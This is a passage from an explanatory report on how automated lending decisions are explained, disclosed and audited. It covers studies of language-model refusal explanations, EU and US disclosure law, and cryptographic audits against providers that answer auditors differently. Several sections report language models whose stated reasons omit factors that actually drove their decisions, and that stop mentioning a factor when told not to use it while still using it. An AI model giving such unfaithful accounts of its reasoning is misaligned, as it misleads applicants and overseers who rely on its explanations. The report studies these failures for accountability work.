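| Larger open models (27 to 32 billion parameters) | 44% to 97% |
| Five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% to 99% |

More capable models do better, and so do models that reason before they write. Switching on or turning up reasoning raised the scores of four open models from 40–77% to 89–99%. But the commercial models averaged only 84% when four or more independent grounds applied.

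The easiest remedy is to ask the model for every rule that led to the refusal. Adding this one sentence to the prompt raised the share of useful explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models with room to improve. Asking the model to tell the applicant what to change didn't help. The bank can also put the full list of reasons from its own rules into the prompt, which raised the average share to 95% for three small models.

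Even these percentages overstate how useful the explanations are, because an explanation counts as useful if some change to the facts it cites would work, even if the model doesn't recommend that change. When 13 models addressed the applicant directly, only 8% to 56% of their explanations contained advice that would have worked exactly as written.

A bank might have another language model check its letters before they go out, but how well this works depends heavily on how the question is worded. When three models in the study judged whether the stated reasons were correct, they rated 84% to 89% of explanations highly and could barely tell the useful ones from the rest. When they judged whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved, the best model separated the two almost perfectly. Human reviewers could use the second question too.

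### Making stated reasons more faithful

A bank that finds an unverbalised factor can try to make the model mention it or stop the factor from affecting the decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do the second. The model decides and explains as usual, another model deletes everything in the question that the explanation didn't credit, and the first model answers again in a fresh conversation. The new answer replaces the old one. If the bank's model refused Wilk and cited only her income and employment, it would decide again without seeing her postcode.

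The faithfulness score compares how much each part of a question changes the model's answer with how often the explanation credits that part. A score of 1 means a perfect match. On general-knowledge questions with a planted hint, the method raised the score from 0.274 to 0.873 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.335 to 0.924 for Gemma-4-12B. The hint had already changed the model's answer on these questions, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

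The gains were smaller on questions designed to provoke social stereotypes, which are closer to lending decisions. Gemma-4-12B's score rose from 0.622 to 0.819, but Qwen3.5-9B's rose only from 0.780 to 0.786, and the margins of error overlap. This is partly because Qwen3.5-9B attributed its answer to different facts each time it answered the same question, so the method kept deleting different facts.

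Luo and colleagues also tried telling the models to ignore the hint. When the hint still changed the answer, Qwen3.5-9B acknowledged this in only 1.9% of cases, down from 22.5%, and Gemma-4-12B never did. The anti-bias instructions in the mortgage audit had a similar effect. Models told not to use a factor seem to stop mentioning it more reliably than they stop using it.

A lender that deletes whatever the first explanation didn't mention might delete Wilk's clean repayment record and deny her a loan she deserved. Her employer's address could still reveal her district. Deletion also doesn't correct an explanation that cites a reason the model didn't use, so the letter might still wrongly give her income as the reason for a refusal.

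Another approach is to train models to predict their own behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The researchers suspected that it was relying on the names "max" and "min" instead of following the arithmetic. When they changed the names to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

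They collected thousands of such cases and trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their response. The models got better at this, including on kinds of prompts that weren't in their training. A model trained this way might be able to answer Wilk's question about another postcode. But as Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone with access to the model can make the edit and check whether the response changes. For a single loan, the bank should run that test several times instead of relying on the model's prediction.

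They also tested three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. None helped another AI system predict the effect of an edit better than it could from the conversation alone. The tools often detected both the relevant feature and the behaviour but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. For now, an auditor will probably learn more from changing the application than from examining the model's internal activity.

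### How far the findings apply to newer models

The mortgage audit found large gaps in small models, but recent tests of much larger models have found little bias of that kind. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. The applications differed only in names that suggested a race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

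In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points in favour of White names to 0.2 in favour of Black ones. Arcuschin and colleagues found much larger effects of race in hiring, of about three to five points. A candidate's position in a list affected rankings at least as much as any demographic cue did. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) similarly found little or no effect of names linked to race, ethnicity or Indian caste when four large open models screened CVs.

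Both studies varied only names, which are a weak signal. The mortgage prompts stated the neighbourhood's minority share, and some of the strongest effects in Arcuschin and colleagues' loan task came from explicit statements about ethnicity or from poor English. A model unaffected by the name "Jamal" might still be affected by a postcode. Vohra and Ravikiran also mostly switched reasoning off and asked only for decisions, so their results can't show whether these models would cite the factors that influence their decisions.

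The study of refusal letters is the best evidence on newer models' explanations, and it suggests that these models leave out far fewer of the grounds for a refusal than small models do, at least when they are given the rules. That task is easier than reporting what influenced their own decision, and none of these studies has repeated the full test for unverbalised factors on the leading models of 2026. Karvonen and colleagues did find cases in which reasoning models' visible reasoning was unfaithful, even though no one had planted a hint.

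Wilk's bank should therefore test the model it uses, with its own prompt and its own kind of applications, rather than assume that it has a 20-point gap because Llama-3.1-8B did, or no gap because names don't affect GPT-5.6 Terra's output. It should test again whenever it changes the model or the prompt. Such testing need not cost much. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of investigating one unexpected behaviour, with 5 to 15 experiments, at one or two dollars.

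## Deciding what must be disclosed and to whom

Dorota Wilk could expose the false reason in her letter if her bank had an online calculator, or if a colleague showed her his approval. Otherwise she depends on what the law makes the bank disclose. More disclosure is not always better, since she might learn nothing from the bank's entire source code, while an examiner with the points table would find the postcode deduction within minutes.

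Decisions about disclosure should therefore consider who could use each piece of information and which false message it would expose. Wilk can compare a stated reason with her own circumstances. She can't judge a claim that the bank treats all neighbourhoods alike, but a journalist or researcher could test it against published figures. A false claim that a person made the decision is hard to disprove without the bank's logs, which usually only a regulator or a court can demand.

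### A €10 phone contract

The leading European case on explanations began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found she wasn't creditworthy enough. The woman, called CK in the court papers, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". People subject to automated decisions have a right to this information under Article 15 of the GDPR. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

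It had given her a score and explained that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, this information showed that her credit standing was very good. Yet the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

In October 2019, a federal court ruled that the agency had broken the law, but CK still received nothing. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, although it had disclosed nothing more since the ruling. CK challenged the city in the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value given to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of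 scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's.

That last item would have let CK compare her case with others, which a single applicant normally cannot do. The Vienna court thought some check of this kind was essential, because otherwise any company could supply incorrect information and the right would be useless. It asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the law guaranteed such a check.

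In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A plausible reason found afterwards doesn't meet that standard. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the agency used, however complex the process was. The agency also had to explain why its real assessment differed from the score it had reported to her.

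The Court held that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. The right exists so that people can express their view and contest the decision, and few people could do that with only a formula. The ruling also prevents a provider from formally complying while hiding the real reason for a decision in technical material.

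The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This would work well for Wilk if the bank covered all four factors on its scorecard. If the bank mentioned only her length of employment, its explanation would again be true but incomplete. The Court didn't say how many variations a company must describe, but a letter that omitted the postcode would hardly let Wilk understand which of her data the bank had used.

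The Court of Justice of the European Union gave CK less than the Vienna court had in mind. It didn't adopt the expert's list or establish a general right for people to verify an explanation themselves, and it left much of the checking to authorities and national courts. The Court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the Austrian court must still decide the dispute itself.

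### The AI Act and its new timetable

CK's right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions, although under the SCHUFA ruling these include a score on which a lender draws strongly. A bank can therefore still try to avoid explaining a decision by claiming that a person made it. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, closes much of this gap.

Under *Article 86*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, people can demand an explanation of a decision that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, whether or not a person took the final step. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An honest explanation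 would expose a false claim that a person decided. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so people in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR.

*Article 13* of the Act, as the European Commission publishes it, requires the developer of a high-risk system (the "provider") to give the organisation using it (the "deployer", such as Wilk's bank) enough information to interpret the output. The developer's instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must cover the system's accuracy, known risks to fundamental rights and, where applicable, its ability to supply information that explains its output. Wilk would never see these instructions, but a bank that buys a scoring model can't tell her the operative reason if the developer hasn't told the bank how to find it.

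The two articles have different start dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It postponed the main duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponed duties include those in Article 13.

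Article 86 is in a different chapter. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the privacy think tank FPF, confirms that the general start date stayed at 2 August 2026, so Article 86 has formally applied since then. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), presented to member states when the delay was still a proposal, concluded that Article 86 "may already apply" but has no practical effect yet. A court could disagree, but the final text kept the same structure. For now, Article 86 is not a reliable way to get an explanation.

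The Act will cover systems already in use by December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank could therefore argue that Article 86 doesn't apply to a model it installed in 2026 and never redesigned. Wilk's scorecard may not even be an AI system under the Act, because the definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output, and a points table written by hand arguably doesn't. The GDPR has no such exception for simple software.

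BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from Europe's main consumer federation, recommends that organisations explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. If an organisation thinks it owes no explanation, BEUC wants it to give reasons for refusing within a short deadline. Both ideas seem sensible. A right that people must invoke does little for someone like Wilk, who has no particular reason to doubt the letter she received.

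### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American credit law already works more like BEUC's proposal. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice with either the specific reasons or a statement of her right to request them. This duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so the lender can't avoid it by claiming human review.

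Under Regulation B, a lender can't simply write that an applicant failed to meet its internal standards or to reach a qualifying score, because those reasons are too vague. The official commentary also requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", a standard close to the European Court's.

The commentary restricts which comparison a lender can use to pick the main reasons from a scorecard. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those at or just above the pass mark. It can use another method if the results are substantially similar. Wilk's bank could make income look like her weakest factor only by comparing her with her neighbours. An American lender that used the same scorecard and compared her with all applicants would have to name her postcode.

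The notice still doesn't have to explain how a factor counted or what would have changed the result. "Postcode, income, length of employment" would be an accurate list, but Wilk might spend years looking for better pay that could never have got her the loan.

In May 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew two circulars on algorithms. Its page *Withdrawn Guidance* lists Circular 2022-03, on complex algorithms. The accounting firm Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) also lists Circular 2023-03, which warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real one. According to the law firm WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, the Bureau said it might reissue some of the withdrawn guidance. The statute, Regulation B and its commentary on reasons remain in force, so a lender that sends a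 wrong reason still breaks the law.

However, applicants can now do less with a correct reason. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that a rule effective from 21 July 2026 removed the regulation's "effects test", which addressed lending practices that disadvantaged a protected group without any intent to discriminate. Someone in a mostly Black district who learned of a postcode deduction would now find it harder to challenge under this regulation, though other laws may still help.

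### Colorado and California

Colorado and California have rules on automated decisions that cover more than credit and take effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado's SB 26-189 replaces an earlier AI law that the state never implemented, and California's rules are regulations under its privacy act. The table is based on the comparison in *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

| | Colorado | California |
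|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Organisations of any size, including nonprofits | Businesses above a threshold for revenue, people's data handled, or income from selling or sharing data |
| Role of the software | It materially influences the decision, even if a person decides | It replaces human decision-making |
| Types of decision | Lending, housing, education, employment, healthcare, insurance, and essential public services and benefits | Lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare |
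| Before the decision | A clear notice that the organisation uses such software | A fuller notice, including the types of data that affect the output, the role of any person, and the alternative process |
| After the decision | Following an adverse outcome, a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role | On request, the system's purpose, how it processed the person's data, its output and how the business used it |

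Zweifel-Keegan adds that Colorado lets people correct factual errors in the data behind an adverse decision, but not opinions, predictions or scores. Wilk could correct her start date at the bus company but not her total of 575. California goes further in another respect, generally requiring businesses to let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Exceptions include some tools that assess ability to do a job, provided the tools work and don't unlawfully discriminate.

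The most important difference is how each state treats human involvement. California's rules don't apply if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. This is a good test of genuine review, because a reviewer who sees only a score and a "confirm" button would fail it. But a business that falsely claims to pass would avoid providing the notices and the opt-out, so the rule gives businesses a reason to make the kind of false claim that applicants find hardest to check. A business has less to gain from that claim in Colorado, where the rule covers software that was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome.

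People in Colorado also get an explanation automatically, while people in California must ask for one. But a Californian who asks should learn more about how the system handled her data. A legislator could sensibly require automatic explanations, as Colorado does, with the content that California requires.

### What employees and the public can see

Disclosing criteria before a decision guards against false justifications better than a refusal letter does, because the provider can't easily invent different criteria afterwards. *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (Rijo, 2026) describes Royal Decree 723/2026, which has required such disclosure to employees since 5 October 2026. Employers must tell each worker in writing that they use automated decision systems. If a system feeds into decisions about pay, hours, tasks, promotion, place of work or dismissal, they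 must also explain its guidelines, criteria and operating rules.

Employers must give new employees this information before they start work and answer existing employees' requests for it within 30 working days. They must also report any change by the day it takes effect, keep proof that they sent the information, and describe the system concretely instead of just citing a law or a collective agreement. If the bus company dismissed Wilk for "low punctuality" but its written criteria didn't mention punctuality, she could take that documented contradiction to a tribunal. The decree offers less to job applicants rejected by screening software, because its duties concern employees.

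Australia requires disclosure to a much broader audience, but in much less detail. From 10 December 2026, as Min reports in *The ADM moment*, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies how computer programs use personal information to make significant decisions or contribute substantially to them. The policy must distinguish decisions that programs make alone from those they only help with. If a bank lists loan refusals as automated in its policy but attributes them to its lending team in letters, anyone who reads both can spot the conflict. Uber's privacy statement similarly contradicted the company's account of its driver deactivations. But privacy policies give no reasons for individual decisions, and most customers never read them.

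For government decisions, the usual form of public disclosure is a register that lists each algorithm with its purpose and the agency using it. These registers appear to be far from complete. *Use of AI in Government* (House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, 2025) found only 33 published records in the United Kingdom as of January 2025, although the government had made the records mandatory for its departments the year before. *Artificial Intelligence* (Government Accountability Office, 2023) found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 out of 20 United States federal agencies. Both registers have probably grown since, but the errors matter as much as the totals. If many systems are missing from a register, the lack of an entry doesn't show that an agency isn't using an algorithm.

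Neither review measured whether anyone outside government used the entries. Probably few benefit claimants do, since an entry describes a system and not their case. Journalists, charities and lawyers are more likely readers, because they can compare an agency's description with letters from many claimants. A register is more useful to them if each letter names the system behind the decision and so lets them find the right entry.

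The EU is building a database of high-risk systems that also includes some that developers have declared exempt from the high-risk rules. Under the 2026 amendments, developers no longer have to register a short summary of the grounds for the exemption, so the public will see which exemption a developer claims but not why the developer thinks it applies. Authorities can still ask for the documented reasons and overrule the developer.

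### What a regulator or court can see

Some evidence is too sensitive to publish but essential for checking the reason given for a decision. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court, not the company, then decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't settle that question in advance, so the Court held that Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

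The authority or court has to weigh the interests case by case. It can order full or partial disclosure, depending on what the applicant needs to protect her rights, but it can't deny her all information. In Wilk's case, a reasonable authority would probably order the bank to reveal the 60-point deduction, because she can't contest the refusal without it. She has much less need to know the points assigned to every other district or how the bank derived them.

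The authority itself should see everything. With the points table, it can recompute Wilk's score and see that the reason in her letter was false. With other applicants' files, it can check whether the bank gives the same reason to people in the same position. It can also check the review logs to see whether anyone opened her file. The GDPR already lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need for their work.

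Under the amended AI Act, bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as those responsible for discrimination law, can also request documentation. They must go through the authority that supervises AI systems, which must get it from the developer or user if necessary. These bodies can request only documentation that the Act requires, and much of that won't exist before December 2027.

Relying on authorities is slow. More than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the ruling in Luxembourg, and that ruling only sent the case back to Vienna. The phone contract would have cost €120 a year, and few people will fight that long for so little. Confidential disclosure to authorities can therefore supplement a good notice but can't replace one.

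### Objections to disclosure

Providers object that people will game a system they understand. The risk depends on which factor is disclosed. If Wilk earns more because she knows that income counts, she becomes better able to repay, which does the bank no harm. If she instead gives her sister's address in another postcode, she improves her score without becoming a safer borrower. But the bank can verify addresses, and the trick works only because postcode is a very indirect measure of whether she will repay.

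Fraud detection is a harder case. If Uber announced exactly how long a detour must be to trigger a suspension, dishonest drivers would stay just below the limit. That is a good reason to withhold the threshold from the public, though the regulator can have it. It does not justify withholding from a suspended driver which trips looked suspicious, because the driver needs those details to explain, for example, that a road was closed.

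Critics usually take concerns about trade secrets too lightly, at least when notices are detailed. Suppose the bank's scorecard has four factors with six bands each, or 24 numbers in all. A notice that lists an applicant's points reveals four of those numbers, so a competitor could reconstruct the whole scorecard from as few as six well-chosen notices. The competitor would still lack the underlying loan records, which it would need to adapt the scorecard to its own customers or update it later.

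The bank could also leave out the numbers and tell Wilk only that a different postcode or four more years with her employer would each have got her the loan, and that no income, however high, would have. This reveals little about the rest of the table but still exposes the false reason. EU law protects a trade secret only if it has commercial value because it is secret, and avoiding embarrassment is not obviously a commercial value. As Cofone and Strandburg argue, providers have an incentive to overstate the harm from disclosure, so somebody else should decide what must be disclosed. Cryptographic proofs may eventually let a bank prove some facts about its model without showing the model to anyone.

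Disclosure threatens privacy mainly when it lets people compare applicants. Wilk would learn a lot from the file of a colleague who got a loan, but the colleague may not want her to know his debts. If he doesn't share the file, a court can examine it for her. The bank can also publish approval rates by district, provided it merges districts with so few applicants that readers could identify individuals. These rates would help a researcher decide where to look, but they wouldn't prove that the postcode caused a difference, since incomes also vary between districts.

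The last objection is that people can't absorb so much information. Masters and colleagues' route experiment supports this, since truthful but irrelevant detail swayed many people. But this is a reason to choose the information better rather than to send less of everything. A notice should put the decisive facts on one page and offer the rest on request. It should not omit a ground that was enough for refusal just to stay short.

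### Who should receive what

The existing laws each cover only part of what is needed. Together with the objections, they suggest the following division.

| Recipient | What to disclose | False messages this can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Decision subject, with every refusal | The data used, every ground that led to the refusal, the effect of changing each main factor, and whether a person reviewed the case | Wrong and incomplete reasons |
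| Employees and customers, in advance | The criteria, the types of data used and the role of the software | Reasons invented after the decision |
| The public, at regular intervals | Which systems are in use, approval rates by group and district, and the numbers of decisions and reviewers | False claims of fairness and implausible claims of human review |
| Regulator or court, on demand | The complete model or points table, decision records, review logs and comparable files | All of these, including claims that only internal records can disprove |

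Nothing in the first row requires Wilk to understand software. Here is the sort of notice many banks might send her:

> After careful consideration, we regret that your application did not meet our lending criteria.

The same bank could replace it with a notice that she can check:

> On 14 September 2026, our scoring software refused your application for a loan of €9,000 (reference 48213). No employee reviewed your file before this decision. You scored 575 points and needed 600. Every applicant starts with 500. We added 40 points for your income, 50 for six years with your employer and 45 for your repayment record, and subtracted 60 for your postcode. You would have received the loan without the postcode deduction (635 points) or with ten years at your employer (605 points). A higher income alone would not have been enough, because the highest income band would have brought you to 595. Your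 repayment record already earned the maximum. No other rule counted against you. We used your last three payslips, an employment start date of 1 March 2020, your credit agency record and your current address. If any of these is wrong, you can send us a correction and we will score your application again. You can also ask for a review by our loan officer Marta Lis, who has authority to reverse this decision. If you doubt this explanation, you can complain to the data protection authority, which can inspect our points table and the record of your application.

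Wilk can check the start date against her contract to see whether the bank has counted only from her last renewal, and she can work out the sum herself. The sentence about income keeps her from seeking a pay rise just to get this loan, and the sentence about other rules commits the bank to having listed everything. The notice makes no general promise of fairness because a letter about one decision can't support such a promise.

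A bank that is very concerned about trade secrets could leave out the second paragraph and the point totals and keep the rest. A bank using a machine-learned model would have no table of points to quote, but it could rerun her application with one factor changed at a time and report which changes reversed the decision. With a language model, it would need to repeat each run and report how often the answer changed.

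Few banks would want to print the sentence about the postcode. Some might drop the deduction instead, which would be a good result if they can't defend it. A dishonest bank could still make up the figures, but it would have to do so consistently. If two bus drivers compared notices and found that six years of service had earned them different numbers of points, they would know something was wrong.

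## Auditing decisions when the provider may answer the auditor differently

Two customers who compare the letters explaining their bank's decisions may find a contradiction, but only by luck. An auditor can search for contradictions systematically, without reading any letters. In an outcome audit, she looks only at the decisions and checks whether the bank approves one group of people more often than another. This can expose a false claim of fairness that no single letter would reveal, as long as the bank gives her the same decisions it gives its customers.

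### Measuring a gap between groups

Suppose a regulator wants to check the bank's assurance that its scoring treats all neighbourhoods alike. An auditor with black-box access can do this in four steps:

1. Choose the cases. She assembles 400 applications, 200 from Dorota Wilk's district and 200 from the rest of the city. Within each group, they should resemble the applications the bank really receives.
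2. Collect the decisions. She submits every application and records whether the bank approves it.
3. Compute the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the two groups' shares of favourable decisions. If the bank approves 130 of the 200 applicants from the rest of the city (65%) and 108 of the 200 from Wilk's district (54%), the gap is 0.11.
4. Compare the gap with a tolerance fixed in advance. If the tolerance is 0.10, the bank fails.

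This procedure detects patterns that explanations can hide. In Zhou and Joachims's study, even a system that ranked defendants by race alone could usually give an acceptable reason. An auditor who ignored the reasons and compared outcomes by race would have seen a large gap.

But an auditor can't infer the cause from the gap alone, since incomes also differ between districts. A paired test is better for finding the operative reason. Wilk also can't learn from an outcome audit whether her own letter was true.

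A small gap can be misleading too. Mistral-7B had almost no gap in the mortgage study by Agarwal and colleagues, yet it gave applicants in minority neighbourhoods vaguer reasons. A bank could also refuse reliable borrowers in Wilk's district and approve unreliable ones, and the approval rate would look fine, because the measure counts approvals regardless of whether the borrowers are reliable. For that reason, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, consider it the easiest fairness measure to manipulate.

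### When the provider recognises the auditor

If the bank can tell which applications come from the auditor, it can score those with a second scorecard that has no postcode deduction. The bank then passes the audit while Wilk's neighbours still lose 60 points. Paired tests are also vulnerable to this, probably more so, because two nearly identical files are easy to spot.

Providers can often recognise an auditor easily. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report that current regulatory practice requires auditors to notify companies in advance. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, add that a company can distort an audit unintentionally. They cite a 2020 study of Facebook and political polarisation, during which the algorithm changed without notice.

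Jeff Horwitz's Reuters report of 31 December 2025, reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, uses internal company documents to describe a deliberate case at Meta. In 2024, Japanese regulators were angry about scam advertisements on Meta's platforms Facebook and Instagram, and the company feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Meta estimated that verification worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue.

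Meta's staff realised that the regulators were judging the company by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the advertisements on its platforms. They identified the keywords and celebrity names people most often used to look for scams there, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted whatever looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms. They wrote that they wanted to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Eventually they went four days without finding a scam advertisement. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the rules Meta had feared. Meta then prepared keyword lists for other countries to "mimic what regulators may search for".

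Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that removing scam advertisements from the library is not misleading. He said the company also removes them from its platforms, so fewer scams in the library mean fewer scams for users. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

Stone is right that the deletions were real, since they removed the advertisements for users too. But the regulators' searches no longer gave a fair sample of the advertisements that remained. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 scam advertisements and the regulators' usual searches return 500 of them. Deleting those 500 would leave the regulators' searches empty, while users could still see 95% of the scam advertisements. The fall in user reports is better evidence of progress, though it doesn't show how much the targeted searches contributed. Meta also ran a broader crackdown in Japan at the time, so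 some of the improvement there was probably genuine.

The European Commission is still investigating Meta's treatment of scams. Its preliminary findings, published on 3 December in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), concern how the company assessed and reduced the risk from scam advertisements, not the Ad Library searches. Meta "firmly" rejects the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

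The Ad Library holds advertisements, not decisions about individuals, so the case is not evidence that banks do the same. It does show that a large company studied how regulators were testing it and improved the test results, which cost less than fixing the underlying problem would have.

### How few answers a provider has to alter

The bank failed the audit of 400 cases by one percentage point. To pass, it would only have to tell the auditor "approve" instead of "refuse" for two applicants from Wilk's district. That would raise the district's approvals from 108 to 110, or 55%, and reduce the gap to 0.10.

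Godinot and colleagues prove that a provider must alter at least (d − ε) × n_min answers to bring the gap within the tolerance, where d is the true gap among the audited cases, ε is the tolerance and n_min is the number of audited cases in the smaller group. This is because one altered answer changes the gap by at most 1/n_min. Here the minimum is 0.01 × 200, or 2 answers. If only 40 of the 400 applicants came from Wilk's district, one altered answer would be enough.

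A verdict that depends on one percentage point is unreliable even if the bank is honest, because luck in the choice of 400 cases typically moves the measured gap by about five points. A larger audit reduces the effect of luck and forces the provider to alter more answers. In a balanced audit of 4,000 cases, the provider must alter 20 answers instead of 2, which is still only one in 200.

### Catching alterations with check questions

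An auditor can look for altered answers by including check questions, which researchers call canaries. These are cases where she already knows from another source what the bank told the customer. Wilk's file would work well because the bank refused her in September. If the bank approves the same file in the audit, the auditor has reason to suspect that it is altering its answers.

The chance that check questions reveal alterations depends on four quantities:

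- n is the number of cases in the audit.
- m is the number of answers the provider alters.
- k is the number of check questions among the cases.
- q is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a check question. If it does recognise one, it answers truthfully.

A provider that doesn't recognise a check question treats it like any other case, and alters the answer with probability m/n. One check question therefore exposes the provider with probability qm/n, and fails to do so with probability 1 − qm/n. If the questions are independent of one another, all k of them fail with probability (1 − qm/n)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

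1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

With two alterations among 400 cases and q = 0.8, five check questions would expose the bank only 2% of the time. The auditor would need 173 check questions, nearly half the audit, for an even chance of exposing it. Check questions are much better at catching a provider that has made many alterations.

The formula also assumes that the provider is as likely to alter its answer to an unrecognised check question as to any other case. But a careful bank would prefer to alter its answers on borderline files, where either decision looks reasonable, while the auditor may be surest of the right answer on clear-cut ones. She should therefore include borderline files among her check questions. To check the bank's answers on those files, a decision it has already sent to a customer is far better than an expert's opinion of what it ought to decide.

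A mismatch can also be innocent. The bank may have updated its scorecard since September, and a language model may decide the same file differently on two runs. If each check question has a 1% chance of an innocent mismatch, an honest bank that answers 20 questions has an 18% chance of at least one mismatch. A single mismatch justifies demanding the bank's records, but it doesn't prove that the bank lied.

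### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

In an ordinary audit, the bank sees exactly which cases count and can alter the smallest number that gets it through. Godinot and colleagues designed a protocol that takes this knowledge away:

1. The auditor and the bank agree on a large set of cases, for example 20,000 applications. Either can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or removals to make it more representative.
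2. The bank decides all 20,000 and commits to its answers by sending the auditor a cryptographic digest of them. The digest doesn't reveal the answers, but the auditor can use it to check that the bank hasn't changed them later.
3. The auditor picks 4,000 cases at random, adds a few check questions, and reads only those answers. The bank doesn't learn which ones she reads.
4. She computes the gap and compares it with the tolerance, as in any outcome audit.

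The third step uses a technique called private information retrieval. In simplified form, the auditor makes a list with a 1 in the position of the answer she wants and a 0 in every other position. She encrypts the list before sending it, so the bank can't tell the 1 from the 0s. The encryption still allows arithmetic, so the bank multiplies each of its answers by the matching entry and adds up the results. The 0s cancel every other answer, so the total is the answer she wanted, still encrypted in a form that only she can decrypt.

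This method is fast enough to use. A request took 0.12 seconds in total with a database of one gibibyte (about a billion bytes) and 3.6 seconds with eight gibibytes. The bank also reveals no more about its model than in an ordinary audit, because the auditor learns only the answers she asks for, which should matter to providers who worry about trade secrets.

The bank can still lie under this protocol, but it doesn't know which part of the set the auditor will sample, so it must make the gap small across the whole set. It also needs a safety margin, since a random sample may show a somewhat larger gap than the full set.

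Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect on three public datasets: credit card customers, the Florida defendants scored by COMPAS, and social media posts labelled for hate speech. They assumed the provider wanted to hide half of its gap and, under the protocol, to have an 80% chance of passing. The auditor read half of the agreed cases. The table gives five of their seven comparisons, with 50 check questions each.

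| Groups compared | True gap | Smaller group's share of cases | Detection in an ordinary audit | Detection under the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants, by race | 0.164 | 34% | 68% | 90% |
| Defendants, by gender | 0.148 | 19% | 44% | 68% |
| Card customers, by gender | 0.028 | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Card customers, by education | 0.044 | 18% | 15% | 27% |
| Posts, by language | 0.008 | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

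Detection roughly doubled where it was low to begin with, but almost entirely because of an assumption about the provider. In all seven comparisons, the safety margin the researchers calculated was larger than the tolerance, so no provider could have achieved it. They assumed instead that the provider would remove its whole gap, which requires altering twice as large a share of its answers as removing half. A calculating provider would probably accept a smaller margin and alter fewer answers.

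The protocol gives small groups little protection. In the language comparison, an auditor using 50 check questions missed the manipulation more than 97% of the time. The gap was tiny and the smaller group made up 8% of the posts, so a provider could remove the gap by altering 26 of the 36,450 answers. Godinot and colleagues recommend choosing the audited cases so that the groups are closer in size.

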